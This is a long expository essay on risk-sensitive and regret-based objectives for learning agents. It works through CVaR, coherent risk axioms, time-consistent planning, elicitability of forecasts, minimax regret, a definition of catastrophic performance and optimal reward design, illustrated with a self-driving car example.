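| CVaR | average of G over the worst fraction α of cases | α above 0.85 | α from 0.225 to 0.85 | α below 0.225 |

The mean–variance objective subtracts a penalty for spread from the average return. Entropic risk is the certain return that has the same expected exponential utility as the gamble, so it ranks policies as that utility does. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) depends only on the worst cases.

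To calculate CVaR for the car, start with α at or below 0.1. The worst cases are then all obstructed roads, and the scores are 0 for parked, −5 for cautious and −50 for fast. Above 0.1, the worst cases also include some trips on a clear road:

- cautious: [0.1 × (−5) + (α − 0.1) × 4] / α = 4 − 0.9/α
- fast: [0.1 × (−50) + (α − 0.1) × 10] / α = 10 − 6/α

Over the worst half of cases (α = 0.5), cautious scores 2.2 and fast scores −2. Cautious scores higher than parked once α exceeds 0.225, the point where cautious's score, 4 − 0.9/α, reaches zero. Fast scores higher than cautious once α exceeds 0.85. At α = 1, the worst fraction includes every case, so CVaR equals the expected return.

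### Six axioms for robots

The worst case always ranks parking first, but each of the other measures can rank any kind of driving first at some setting, so the example gives little reason to choose one measure over another. Majumdar and Pavone look for reasons in axioms from finance. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and requires each owner to deposit enough money to cover the robot's uncertain cost Z (a return with its sign reversed). The risk measure ρ(Z) is the size of the deposit.

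| Axiom | Condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If Z never exceeds Z′, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′) | A robot that costs no more than another, whatever happens, needs no larger deposit |
| Translation invariance | ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c | A certain fee of c requires exactly c more |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(bZ) = bρ(Z) for b ≥ 0 | Counting in cents instead of euros changes only the units |
| Subadditivity | ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) | One robot may do well when the other fails |
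| Comonotone additivity | ρ(Z + Z′) = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) if the two costs rise and fall together | Robots that fail in the same conditions offer no protection against each other's failures |
| Law invariance | If Z and Z′ have the same distribution, then ρ(Z) = ρ(Z′) | The size and chance of a cost matter, but not which event causes it |

Measures that satisfy the first four axioms are called coherent. Philippe Artzner and three colleagues introduced this class for financial risks in 1999. Measures that satisfy all six axioms are called distortion risk measures. By a theorem, they are exactly the weighted averages of CVaRs at different fractions α. Expected cost, the worst case and CVaR are all distortion risk measures.

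Mean–variance violates monotonicity. Suppose β is 1 and the agent can choose either a sure return of 0 or an even chance of 0 or 10. The gamble has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores −20, and the agent chooses the sure 0 even though the gamble cannot do worse. The variance penalises good surprises as heavily as bad ones. Majumdar and Pavone say that mean–variance satisfies only law invariance, but it also satisfies translation invariance, since adding a constant moves the mean by that amount and leaves the variance unchanged. Violating monotonicity is still enough to rule out mean–variance as a general measure, although they note that it is very popular in robotics.

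Value at risk, which banks used widely, has a different flaw. It is the return at the edge of the worst fraction α of cases, and it ignores how bad the cases beyond that edge are. At α = 0.15, fast driving has a value at risk of 10, because crashes make up only 0.1 of cases, and this would stay at 10 even if a crash scored minus a million. Value at risk also violates subadditivity. If two fast cars crash independently, the chance of at least one crash is 0.19, and the value at risk of their total return is 10 − 50 = −40. The two cars together therefore need a deposit of 40, even though neither needs one alone. In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced value at risk with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

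The axioms are not equally convincing outside finance. Majumdar and Pavone themselves question subadditivity and comonotone additivity for a humanoid robot that has to keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target. The robot can't do one without the other, so it is unclear what it would mean to assess the two risks separately. Positive homogeneity also seems doubtful. If a loss becomes ten times as large, rather than just being expressed in a different currency, it may bankrupt the owner, who may reasonably want a deposit more than ten times as large. Entropic risk allows this. It satisfies monotonicity, translation invariance and law invariance but not the other three axioms.

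All the axioms also assume that costs are in money. This gives the deposit a clear meaning, but the designer must already have put a price on injuries.

### What could settle the fraction?

A designer who accepts all six axioms must still choose α, or a set of weights on several values of α. For the car, this choice determines which option ranks first, because parked, cautious and fast each do so under some distortion measure.

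A regulator could set the fraction, as financial regulators do for banks. Majumdar and Pavone expect that regulators may one day require robots to use approved risk measures. A common fraction would make different companies' cars comparable, but the regulator would still have to justify the one it chose.

A designer could also infer the fraction from people's behaviour. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) fitted a CVaR model to the choices of 792 people in an existing experiment. On each of 200 trials, participants made two successive choices for a reward whose probability drifted over time. After a penalty for the model's extra parameters, allowing α to fall below 1 improved the fit for 40 per cent of participants, many of whom had an α below 0.2. In a model without risk aversion, some of their caution appeared instead as slow learning or a habit of repeating the last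 choice. The study suggests that people differ too much for one fraction to represent them all. The stakes were tiny, and Gagne and Dayan did not test whether the same people would be as cautious in other settings.

Vamplew and colleagues propose an agent that learns policies for many values of α at once, so the user can pick one after seeing how each behaves. This makes the choice easier, since a passenger who can't say whether α should be 0.3 or 0.8 can still recognise that both lead to cautious driving. It works less well when the person at risk is someone other than the user, such as a pedestrian.

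A designer can also choose a measure according to how confident they are in the probabilities. Every coherent measure equals the worst expected cost over some set of probability distributions. In the driving example, CVaR with α above 0.1 equals the expected return when the chance of an obstruction rises from 0.1 to 0.1/α. Over the worst half of cases, that chance is 0.2, and fast driving scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2, as before. The threshold of α = 0.85 corresponds to a chance of about 0.12. So fast driving is best only if the designer is confident that no more than about 12 per cent of roads are obstructed, and parking is best only if the figure could exceed 44 per cent. Engineers can investigate how often roads are obstructed more easily than they can investigate an attitude to risk. However, this argument justifies caution only when the estimate may be poor, so it doesn't support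 a passenger who is cautious despite knowing that the chance is exactly 0.1.

### What giving up independence means

Unlike a curved utility, CVaR can violate the independence axiom. Averaged over the worst half of cases, cautious driving scores 2.2 and parking scores 0, but choosing between them with a fair coin scores −0.5, which is worse than either. With the coin, the car drives and meets an obstruction with probability 0.05, and it stays parked in the rest of the worst half, so the score is 0.05 × (−5)/0.5 = −0.5.

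The best-known evidence that people also violate independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who described two pairs of gambles in the 1950s. In the usual presentation, one of 100 numbered tickets decides the prize, here in millions of dollars:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

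Suppose A pays 1 million for certain, while B pays 5 million with probability 0.10, 1 million with probability 0.89 and nothing otherwise. C pays 1 million with probability 0.11, and D pays 5 million with probability 0.10; otherwise they pay nothing. Many people choose A over B because A is certain, and D over C because the chances of winning are similar and D's prize is larger. Maximising expected utility cannot produce both choices, whatever the utility function u. With payoffs in millions, preferring A to B requires 0.11u(1) to be greater than 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), and preferring D to C requires it to be less. A distortion measure can produce both choices. For example, if the score is half the mean plus half the average over the worst 1 per cent of outcomes, A scores 1 and B scores 0.695, while D scores 0.25 and C scores 0.055.

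Defenders of expected utility reply that the table shows the common choices are a mistake. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they should not affect either choice. On tickets 1 to 11, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, first made the common choices but reversed one of them after setting out the tickets this way.

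Others stand by both choices and say that the prizes don't fully describe the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million is more painful than winning nothing in a gamble that was likely to fail, and a utility function can include that pain. This makes the choices consistent with the axiom, but if we may redescribe outcomes whenever a choice violates it, the axiom no longer rules anything out. The reply is also less useful for a car, which feels no disappointment, unless its passengers would feel it.

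Gagne and Dayan point out that distortion measures fit the dual theory of choice, which the economist Menahem Yaari published in 1987. Yaari's theory replaces the independence axiom of expected utility, which concerns mixing the chances of two gambles, with one about combining their payments, and keeps the other axioms. It is hard to say which of the two axioms is more rational for a single choice. An agent that chooses in stages has a further reason to care about independence, because without it the agent may abandon its own plans.

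### Plans that the agent abandons halfway

We can restate an example from Gagne and Dayan as a drive. A car sets out on a main road. With probability 0.9, the road is clear and the return is 2. Otherwise the road is closed, and the car can either turn back for a return of 0 or try a side street, which gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. The car evaluates plans using CVaR with α = 0.1.

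Before the car leaves, the worst tenth of cases are exactly those in which the road is closed. In those cases, turning back scores 0 and the side street averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, so the car plans to use the side street. When it reaches the closure, it applies the same measure to the rest of the trip. The worst tenth of side-street trips score −2, so the car turns back, even though its plan already accounted for the closure.

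An agent that maximises expected utility over the same outcomes has no such conflict. Its expected utility at the start is 0.9 times the utility of a clear road plus 0.1 times the expected utility after a closure, so the best choice after a closure is also the best one to plan at the start.

A designer can keep CVaR consistent by holding the car to its original plan. The car then uses α = 1 at the closure, because every case it still faces was in the worst tenth at the start, and it takes the side street. But Majumdar and Pavone also want an agent's decisions not to depend on events that can no longer happen, and this plan violates that condition. If the probability of a closure had been 0.9, the same rule would have made the car turn back from an identical position.

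The other repair is to nest the measure. The car applies CVaR at the last stage, treats the result as the value of reaching that stage, applies CVaR to those values one stage earlier, and so on back to the start. For costs, the formula is

ρ₀ = Z₀ + ρ(Z₁ + ρ(Z₂ + …))

Under this rule, the car plans from the start to turn back, and does so. Majumdar and Pavone recommend nested distortion measures for tasks with several stages. They admit that the result is hard to interpret, because it is a tail average of tail averages rather than an average over the worst tenth of trips.

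Nesting can also make an agent extremely cautious. Gagne and Dayan extend their example so that, after the closure, three further unlucky events, each with probability 0.1, lead to a return of −5. At the start, the chance of this is only one in 10,000. But the bad branch makes up the whole worst tenth of outcomes at every stage, so the nested CVaR at the start is also −5. An agent with nested CVaR therefore prefers a certain return of −4 to setting out.

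They also compared the methods on a grid with a goal worth 3 on the right, an exit worth −2 on the left and a lava pit worth −15 below. Moving right carried twice the risk of slipping downwards. With α = 0.18, the agent that kept to its original plan always headed for the goal, even beside the lava. The agent with nested CVaR left by the exit immediately. The agent that reapplied the same CVaR at each step set out for the goal but turned back if it slipped. For a designer who judges whole trips, keeping to the original plan seems the better fix, because it optimises the quantity they chose.

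### Learning a cautious policy

Keeping to the original plan requires memory, but one extra number is enough. CVaR can be written as

CVaR(G) = max over b of { b − E[max(b − G, 0)]/α }

Here b is a target, and the expected value is the average amount by which the return falls short of it. For any fixed b, the agent only has to minimise that shortfall, so it needs to know its situation and how far it is from the target. In the drive above, a target of 1 gives the plan's score of 0.7. At the closure, turning back always falls short by 1, while the side street falls short by 0.3 on average, so the car takes the side street. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies this method to a return learned from human feedback and finds that the best policy with the extra number needs no randomness.

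The agent learns the size of the shortfall only at the end of a trajectory, so the signal is sparse. Many methods instead learn the distribution of future returns in each situation and pick the action with the best CVaR. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) cites a 2022 proof by Lim and Malik that these methods optimise neither the CVaR of the whole return nor nested CVaR. A designer who adds CVaR to a standard algorithm in this way may therefore get an agent that is cautious in some sense but does not optimise any measure the designer chose.

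For agents that run indefinitely, *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method for minimising the long-run CVaR of costs. This objective concerns the worst moments of continuing operation rather than the worst complete trips.

### Why CVaR forecasts are hard to compare

Suppose two engineering teams forecast a car's CVaR, and a regulator wants to use the car's record to judge which team forecasts better. The regulator needs a scoring function S(x, y), which gives the penalty for forecasting x when the outcome is y. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if some scoring function has its lowest expected penalty only at the quantity's true value. Squared error is such a function for the mean, and absolute error is one for the median. Elicitability in this sense is unrelated to eliciting preferences from people.

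The scoring function has to match the quantity being forecast. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated a volatile asset and compared a statistician who knew the true process and reported the mean with an optimist who always forecast 5 and a pessimist who always forecast 0.05. The statistician scored best on squared error, the pessimist narrowly scored best on absolute error, and the optimist scored best on relative error.

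Gneiting proves that no scoring function works for CVaR, and the driving example shows why. At α = 0.225, parking and cautious driving both have a CVaR of 0. If a scoring function works, a forecast of 0 must have the lowest expected penalty for each. A forecast's expected penalty for a coin toss between the two is the average of its expected penalties for each, so 0 must also be the best forecast for the coin toss. But the CVaR of the coin toss is 0.05 × (−5)/0.225, or about −1.1. Comparing average penalties therefore can't show which CVaR forecast is best, whatever scoring function is used, as *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) concludes for any quantity that isn't elicitable.

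Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, found a way around this by scoring CVaR together with value at risk. If v is the forecast of value at risk and c the forecast of CVaR, one function of the kind they describe is

S(v, c, y) = e^c [c − v − 1 + max(v − y, 0)/α]

For any c, the expected penalty is lowest when v is the true value at risk. The bracket then averages c − 1 − CVaR, and e^c times this average is lowest when c equals the true CVaR. The result requires the value at risk to be unique, which it usually is for continuous returns but may not be in a table with only a few outcomes.

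So the regulator can compare the teams if each submits forecasts of both value at risk and CVaR. But the score applies to the pair, and a team with the better CVaR forecast can lose because its value-at-risk forecast is worse. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) suggests estimating value at risk first and then CVaR.

This makes CVaR harder to check than the mean, but that seems a weak reason to reject CVaR, since a regulator can ask for the second number. Fissler and Ziegel cite a proof by Ziegel that the mean is the only distortion measure that is elicitable by itself, so a regulator who required this as well as the six axioms would be left with expected return as the only objective.

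## When is regret a better measure than value?

Expected return and CVaR both require probabilities. If nobody knows how often roads are obstructed, the driving table has two columns of returns and no weights for combining them. A designer can then judge each policy by its regret, which is how far its return falls short of the best alternative's.

People use regret both to make decisions and to measure learning. As a decision rule, it selects a policy when the probabilities, or the rewards themselves, are unknown. As a yardstick, it measures how much an agent loses while it finds out which option is best. (Some researchers also use regret to model how people state preferences, which belongs with elicitation.)

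Let G(a, s) be the return of option a in state s, where a state is one way the world might be, such as a clear road. The regret of a in s is

regret(a, s) = max over b of G(b, s) − G(a, s)

In the driving example, the best return is 10 on a clear road and 0 on an obstructed one, so the regrets are:

| Policy | Road clear | Road obstructed | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | 10 | 0 | 10 |
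| Cautious | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Fast | 0 | 50 | 50 |

If the designer does know the probabilities, minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected return. With a 0.1 chance of an obstruction, the expected regrets are 9 for parked, 5.9 for cautious and 5 for fast. Each is 9 minus the policy's expected return, because the best available return averages 9 whichever policy the car follows. Regret can change the decision only if the designer does something other than average it with known probabilities.

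### Minimax regret

In 1951 Leonard Savage suggested choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest:

choose a to minimise: max over s of [ max over b of G(b, s) − G(a, s) ]

This rule, minimax regret, makes the car drive cautiously. Maximin, the worst-case rule from the previous section, leaves it parked.

The main argument for regret over maximin is that a payment the decision can't affect may change which action maximin selects, but it leaves the regrets the same. Suppose an insurer pays the passenger 60 whenever the road is obstructed, whatever the car does. On an obstructed road, parked now returns 60, cautious 55 and fast 10. The worst-case returns become 0, 4 and 10, so maximin switches from parking to driving fast. The payment seems to be no reason to switch, since the passenger receives it whichever action the car takes. The regrets don't change because the payment raises every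 return on an obstructed road by 60, including the best one.

This argument assumes that differences in return are the right thing to compare. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that nobody had shown this. Getting 3 when 5 was available may not be as regrettable as getting 9 when 11 was.

### An unused option can change the choice

Chernoff had another objection, which he considered very serious. Suppose the car can also send a clearance truck ahead. On a clear road the truck is an expensive waste and the return is −20. On an obstructed road it opens the way and the return is 8. The best return on an obstructed road rises from 0 to 8, so the regrets there rise too:

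| Policy | Road clear | Road obstructed | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Cautious | 6 | 13 | 13 |
| Fast | 0 | 58 | 58 |
| Truck | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The car now stays parked. Adding the truck reversed the order of parking and cautious driving, even though the car doesn't use the truck and nothing about those two options has changed. The earlier choice of cautious driving also depended on an unused option, fast driving. If the only choices are parking and cautious driving, the largest regret is 4 for parking and 5 for cautious driving, so the car parks. Adding fast driving makes it drive cautiously, and adding the truck makes it park again.

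Letting the car choose at random doesn't remove the problem. Without the truck, the car minimizes its maximum expected regret by driving cautiously on 50 trips out of 51 and fast on the other. With the truck, it does so by parking on seven trips out of nine and driving cautiously on the other two.

Comparing options only in pairs would keep other options from affecting each comparison, but the results can be circular. Suppose that in three kinds of weather, route A returns 0, 1 and 3, route B returns 3, 0 and 1, and route C returns 1, 3 and 0. When only A and B are compared, A's largest regret is 3 and B's is 2, so B wins. By the same calculation, C beats B, and A beats C.

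One reply to the objection is that a new option can be evidence. If a taxi company keeps a clearance truck on call, obstructions are probably common, so a cautious car has reason to reconsider its choice. But this reply doesn't defend minimax regret in particular, because the car should reconsider under any rule that uses the evidence.

A better reply is that the new option is relevant. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) shows that minimax regret satisfies a weaker independence condition, under which adding an option can't change the order of the others unless the new option is the unique best in some state. The truck is the unique best on an obstructed road, and fast driving was the unique best on a clear one. Adding an option that returned 5 and −10 would not have changed the order of the others. Once the truck is available,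 a cautious car that meets an obstruction has missed 8 points that were unavailable before.

That explains why the regrets change, but someone who cares only about what the car gets has no reason to mind what it missed. The dependence also lets whoever lists the options influence what the cars do. A manager could keep the cars parked, for example, by adding an expensive option that no car will ever take.

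### Milnor's axioms

Other rules for choosing without probabilities have faults of their own. The mathematician John Milnor compared several of them by their axioms, first in a research memorandum, *Games Against Nature* (1951), and then in a published version in 1954. Besides maximin and minimax regret, he considered two rules:

- The equal-weights rule, named after Laplace, averages the returns as if every state were equally likely. The scores are 0 for parked, −0.5 for cautious and −20 for fast, so the car parks.
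- The economist Leonid Hurwicz's rule scores an option as α times its worst return plus 1 − α times its best, where α measures pessimism. The car drives fast if α is below 0.12, drives cautiously if it is between 0.12 and 0.44, and parks if it is higher.

All four rules satisfy six of Milnor's ten axioms. They rank all the options consistently, ignore how the options and states are labelled, and prefer an option that is better in every state. Their rankings are also continuous, don't depend on the unit or zero point of the returns, and don't change when someone adds an option that is no better than an existing one in any state. The rules differ on the other four axioms:

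| Axiom | Condition | Equal weights | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row adjunction | Adding an option doesn't reorder the old ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Column linearity | Adding the same amount to every return in one state changes nothing | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Column duplication | Adding an exact copy of a state changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
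| Convexity | Tossing a coin between two equally good options is no worse than either | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Minimax regret violates row adjunction in the truck example, and maximin violates column linearity in the insurance payment example. Hurwicz's rule violates convexity whenever α is below 1, which is when it differs from maximin. Suppose one option returns 10 only in the first of three states, another returns 10 only in the second, and both return 0 otherwise. With α at 0.5, each scores 5. A coin toss between them has an expected return of 5 in each of the first two states and 0 in the third, so it scores only 2.5.

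The equal-weights rule depends on how finely the designer divides the states, so it violates a condition that *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) calls state-individuation invariance. If the designer lists "clear and dry" and "clear and wet" separately, with the same returns in both, cautious driving averages 1 and beats parking. With eight kinds of clear road, fast driving wins. Adding copies of a column to the table doesn't change the regrets.

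No rule can satisfy all ten axioms. Milnor showed that the equal-weights rule is the only one that combines a consistent ranking, indifference to labels, a preference for options that are better in every state, row adjunction and column linearity. Anyone who accepts these five must therefore give up column duplication. Minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies a different set, which includes column duplication and column linearity but not row adjunction. This suggests that minimax regret suits a designer who knows which options to compare but may be unsure how to divide up the states.

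Puppe and Schlag show that the axioms single out one rule only if the ranges of possible returns in different states overlap at more than a single value. If every return in one state is below every return in another, a rule that ignores either state can satisfy the same axioms. The original driving table doesn't meet the overlap condition, because the two ranges share only 0, which is the best return on an obstructed road and the worst on a clear one.

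### When the rewards are unknown

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies minimax regret to the case where a designer knows how the environment works but not exactly what to reward. The "states" in Savage's rule become possible reward functions, and the options are all the policies available to the agent. The model of the environment determines the set of policies, so nobody has to list them by hand.

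Suppose the chance of an obstruction is known to be 0.1, but the score for a crash, c, could be anywhere from −100 to −20. Fast driving then has an expected return of 9 + 0.1c, which is between −1 and 7, while cautious driving has an expected return of 3.1 and parking 0. The maximum regret for fast driving is 4.1, when c is −100 and cautious driving is best. It is 3.9 for cautious driving and 7 for parking, both when c is −20 and fast driving is best. The car drives cautiously because that has the smallest maximum regret, and the designer knows that no policy can be more than 3.9 better on average.

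In general, let f list how often a policy is expected to take each action in each situation, with later occasions discounted. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding up the results gives the expected return, r·f. Minimax regret is then

min over f of max over r of max over g of (r·g − r·f)

Here f is the chosen policy, r is a reward function within the known limits, and g is the best rival policy under r. Each comparison uses one reward function for the whole trajectory. This makes the problem hard to solve one step at a time, because an adversary who could choose new rewards at each step would be too powerful.

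Regan and Boutilier instead alternate between two calculations. The first finds the best policy against a short list of pairs, each consisting of a reward function and a rival policy. The second finds the pair that gives this policy the most regret. If that regret is greater than the maximum regret found in the first calculation, the pair joins the list and both calculations are repeated. When the two regret figures agree, the policy is optimal. The second calculation is slow because it involves a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action. A faster approximation had an average error in minimax regret of well under 10 per cent.

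Regret can also help a designer decide which questions to ask. In the driving example, the designer could ask whether a crash is worse than −60. If so, cautious driving is the best policy for every remaining value of c, so its regret is zero. If not, the regret of fast driving is at most 0.1. A single answer almost settles the choice, even though it leaves a 40-point range for the crash score.

Regan and Boutilier tested this idea with questions of the form "is this reward at least b?". To choose each question, they weighted the uncertainty about each reward by how often the current policy or its strongest rival would collect it. On 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions (50 unknown rewards), they found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. About 68 per cent of the original uncertainty, measured by the total width of the reward ranges, remained. Always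 asking about the widest range left only about 16 per cent but lowered the regret more slowly.

They also ran the procedure with maximin policies in place of minimax regret. Except at the start, the regret-based method produced policies with better guaranteed values as well as lower regret, even though maximin optimises the guaranteed value directly. The regret-based method's questions were more useful. In a simulated problem of allocating computing resources between two servers, they covered only 12 per cent of the 900 state–action pairs and reduced regret almost to zero after 200 questions. The maximin method's questions covered 68 per cent.

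These results support using regret to decide what to ask. However, a program answered every question correctly. A person might make mistakes, and a wrong answer could rule out the true reward function. A designer who can assign probabilities to the possible reward functions may prefer to average over them, which is the Bayesian approach discussed in a later section.

### Regret as a measure of learning

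In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it doesn't know. It learns about an option only by trying it. Let μ* be the average reward of the best option and rₜ the reward at trial t. The cumulative regret after T trials is

R(T) = Tμ* − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r(T)]

Suppose the car can make many trips but isn't given the average rewards of its three policies, which are 0 for parking, 3.1 for driving cautiously and 4 for driving fast. Parking adds 4 points of regret each time, and driving cautiously adds 0.9. If the car parks 10 times, drives cautiously 20 times and drives fast 70 times, its cumulative regret is 10 × 4 + 20 × 0.9 = 58. If it always drives cautiously, its regret keeps growing by 0.9 per trip. If an agent's cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of trials, its average reward approaches that of the best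 policy.

Within a single problem, regret ranks agents exactly as total expected reward does, because Tμ* is the same for all of them. Regret is more informative across problems. An agent that averages 3 has little left to learn if the best option averages 3.1, but a lot if the best option averages 10. Total reward alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

Cumulative regret also doesn't favour caution in the driving example, whereas minimax regret does. It compares averages, so a car that does well by this measure learns to drive fast, and would crash seven times on average in 70 fast trips.

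### Which alternatives should count?

The formula compares the agent with the best fixed action, which is a low standard if circumstances vary in ways the agent can observe. Suppose half of all days are wet, cautious driving always returns 4, and fast driving returns 10 on dry days and −50 on wet ones. The best fixed action is cautious driving, but the best policy drives fast only on dry days and averages 7. A car that is always cautious therefore has no regret relative to the best fixed action, but a regret of 3 points a day relative to the best policy.

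The choice is harder when the environment reacts to the agent. Suppose a car merges into the same traffic every day, and other drivers give way if it yielded the day before. Its returns are:

| Action | Others give way | Others don't |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 3 | 0 |
| Push in | 4 | 1 |

A car that always pushes in earns 1 point a day. If we hold the other drivers' behaviour fixed, yielding would have earned 0, so the car has no regret. But if it had yielded from the beginning, the others would have given way and it would have earned 3 points a day. Policy regret takes this reaction into account, and here it is about 2 points a day. It is hard to measure because it depends on a history that never happened, and a single run may not reveal what that history would have been.

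Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, propose a measure for agents that never stop learning. Such an agent can't go back to its starting point for another attempt, and its environment may be too complex for any fixed policy to remain best. They keep discounted reward as the agent's goal but judge the agent from the situations that it actually reaches. A deviation φ is a systematic change to the agent's policies, such as replacing them all with one fixed policy. The regret for not making that change is

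ρ = (1/T) Σₜ ( E[Gₜ with φ | hₜ] − E[Gₜ without φ | hₜ] )

where hₜ is the agent's history up to time t and Gₜ is its discounted return from then on, up to a distant horizon. An agent is "hindsight rational" for a set of deviations if this regret approaches zero for each of them.

The environment can react to the deviation after time t, but the history before t does not change. With a discount factor of 0.9, the pushy car's expected return is 10 from any day onwards. If it switched to yielding, it would earn 0 on the first day and 3 a day after that, for a return of 27. Its regret is therefore 17 at every step, which exposes the mistake that the simpler comparison did not show.

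Deviation regret can also be estimated from experience if the agent acts randomly enough, by giving more weight to actions that the deviation would have made more likely. This seems to be an advantage over policy regret, though Bowling and Elelimy offer only a framework, without an algorithm or an experiment.

The disadvantage of regret is that an agent can reduce it by ruining its own prospects. If a car wrecks itself on its first trip, every policy earns the same return from then on, so the car's average regret falls towards zero. Bowling and Elelimy acknowledge that their measure can't rank all agents, since different agents reach different situations. They recommend it for judging whether an agent adapts well, and accept that benchmarks may still need expected return.

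### Why falling short of the best is not the same as doing harm

The wrecked car would have a large regret if we compared it with the best policy from the start, but a large regret doesn't show that an agent has done harm. Suppose the best possible assistant would be worth 100 and having no assistant is worth 10. An assistant worth 40 has a regret of 60 and is still very useful. If having no assistant is worth 70 instead, the same assistant has the same regret but makes things worse. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes this objection to theories that measure misaligned AI only by its distance from the optimum.

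The worst possible value is an unsuitable reference point because it is the score of a capable agent that sets out to do harm, whereas the concern here is an agent that causes a catastrophe while pursuing something else. Some researchers set zero at the score of an agent that acts at random, but what that score means depends on the environment. Random actions would hardly affect a large Minecraft world but could be disastrous elsewhere.

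Marklund and colleagues use two other reference points:

- Baseline value, V∅, is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. An agent that scores below it does harm.
- Orthogonal value, V⊥, is the expected return of a trajectory that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, it is statistically independent of the true reward and follows the simplest probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe.

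Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η from 0 to 1, if

V ≤ V∅ − η(V∅ − V⊥)

η measures the fraction of the difference between the two reference values that the agent has destroyed. It is tiny if the agent knocks over a vase and about 1 if the agent undoes everything that people have built.

Their example is a 48-by-48 grid in which each square represents a state of the world. One randomly placed square is the most desired and another is the most detested. The reward is close to 1 near the first and close to −1 near the second. People have already brought the world near the desired square, and without an agent they tend to move it closer. With a discount factor of 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the present state and 3.7 from further improvement. The orthogonal value is 0 because an unrelated trajectory is as likely to be near the detested square as the desired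 one.

No step earns more than 1, so no policy in this grid can be worth more than 10. An agent worth 7 is therefore at most 3 points below the best policy, but it is worse than having no agent, and its η is about 0.1. An agent worth 3.9 has destroyed half the difference, so its η is 0.5.

Marklund and colleagues use Minecraft to argue that a fall to the orthogonal value should count as a catastrophe. If players have spent years building a city, filling the world with random blocks would destroy it. That outcome would still be much better than the worst case, which might be a city of giant spiders for a designer with a phobia of them. The argument is informal, and it holds only if no very short program describes a good city. The definition also requires the baseline to be above the orthogonal value, which they expect in realistic cases but don't prove in general.

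The baseline seems the more useful of the two for most designers, because they can often estimate what would happen without the agent. It doesn't replace regret, since an agent that leaves a bad situation unchanged does no harm by this standard, however much good it could have done. Both reference values are also averages. In the original driving table, the baseline is 0 if the car stays parked without the agent. Fast driving has an expected return of 4, so it counts as beneficial even though one trip in ten ends in a crash.

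## How do designers choose reward functions in practice?

As the first section explained, agents often learn faster from a reward that differs from the performance measure. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, ask which reward would be best. They call the performance measure "fitness", a term from evolution. An animal's fitness is its reproductive success, but it finds eating, exploring and playing rewarding.

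### The optimal reward problem

The designer's problem is to find the reward function

R* = argmax over R of E[F(A(R))]

A(R) is the policy that an algorithm learns under the reward R, and F is the fitness of that policy. The expected value averages over randomness in learning and over the environments the agent may face. The best reward therefore depends on the algorithm and the environments as well as on F.

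The grid of food and water in the first section is a version of an example from this paper, called Hungry-Thirsty. In the original, the agent lives for 75,000 steps, and its fitness is again the number of steps without hunger. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number from −1 to 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst. Rewarding the agent only for being fed, with 0 for everything else, did very poorly. The best reward function was:

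| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, the reward is 0.04 lower per step when the agent is thirsty, although fitness doesn't depend on thirst. Some reward functions with a thirst penalty achieved higher fitness than the best one without, and fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. When the penalty was much larger, the agent drank so much that it seldom ate.

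In a second experiment, food was inside closed boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalised hungry agents less when a box was half-open. Agents with this reward learned to open the empty boxes and could eat as soon as food appeared.

### Why a different reward can help

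Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, explain these results by the agent's limitations. In their main example, a simulated bird hunts for worms in three corridors, and the designer judges it by how many worms it eats. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm is further away than that, a reward for eating doesn't favour any direction, so the bird wanders at random. An extra reward for actions the bird hasn't taken recently makes it search systematically. In some cases, this helped as much as planning two steps further ahead. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, the extra reward made no difference.

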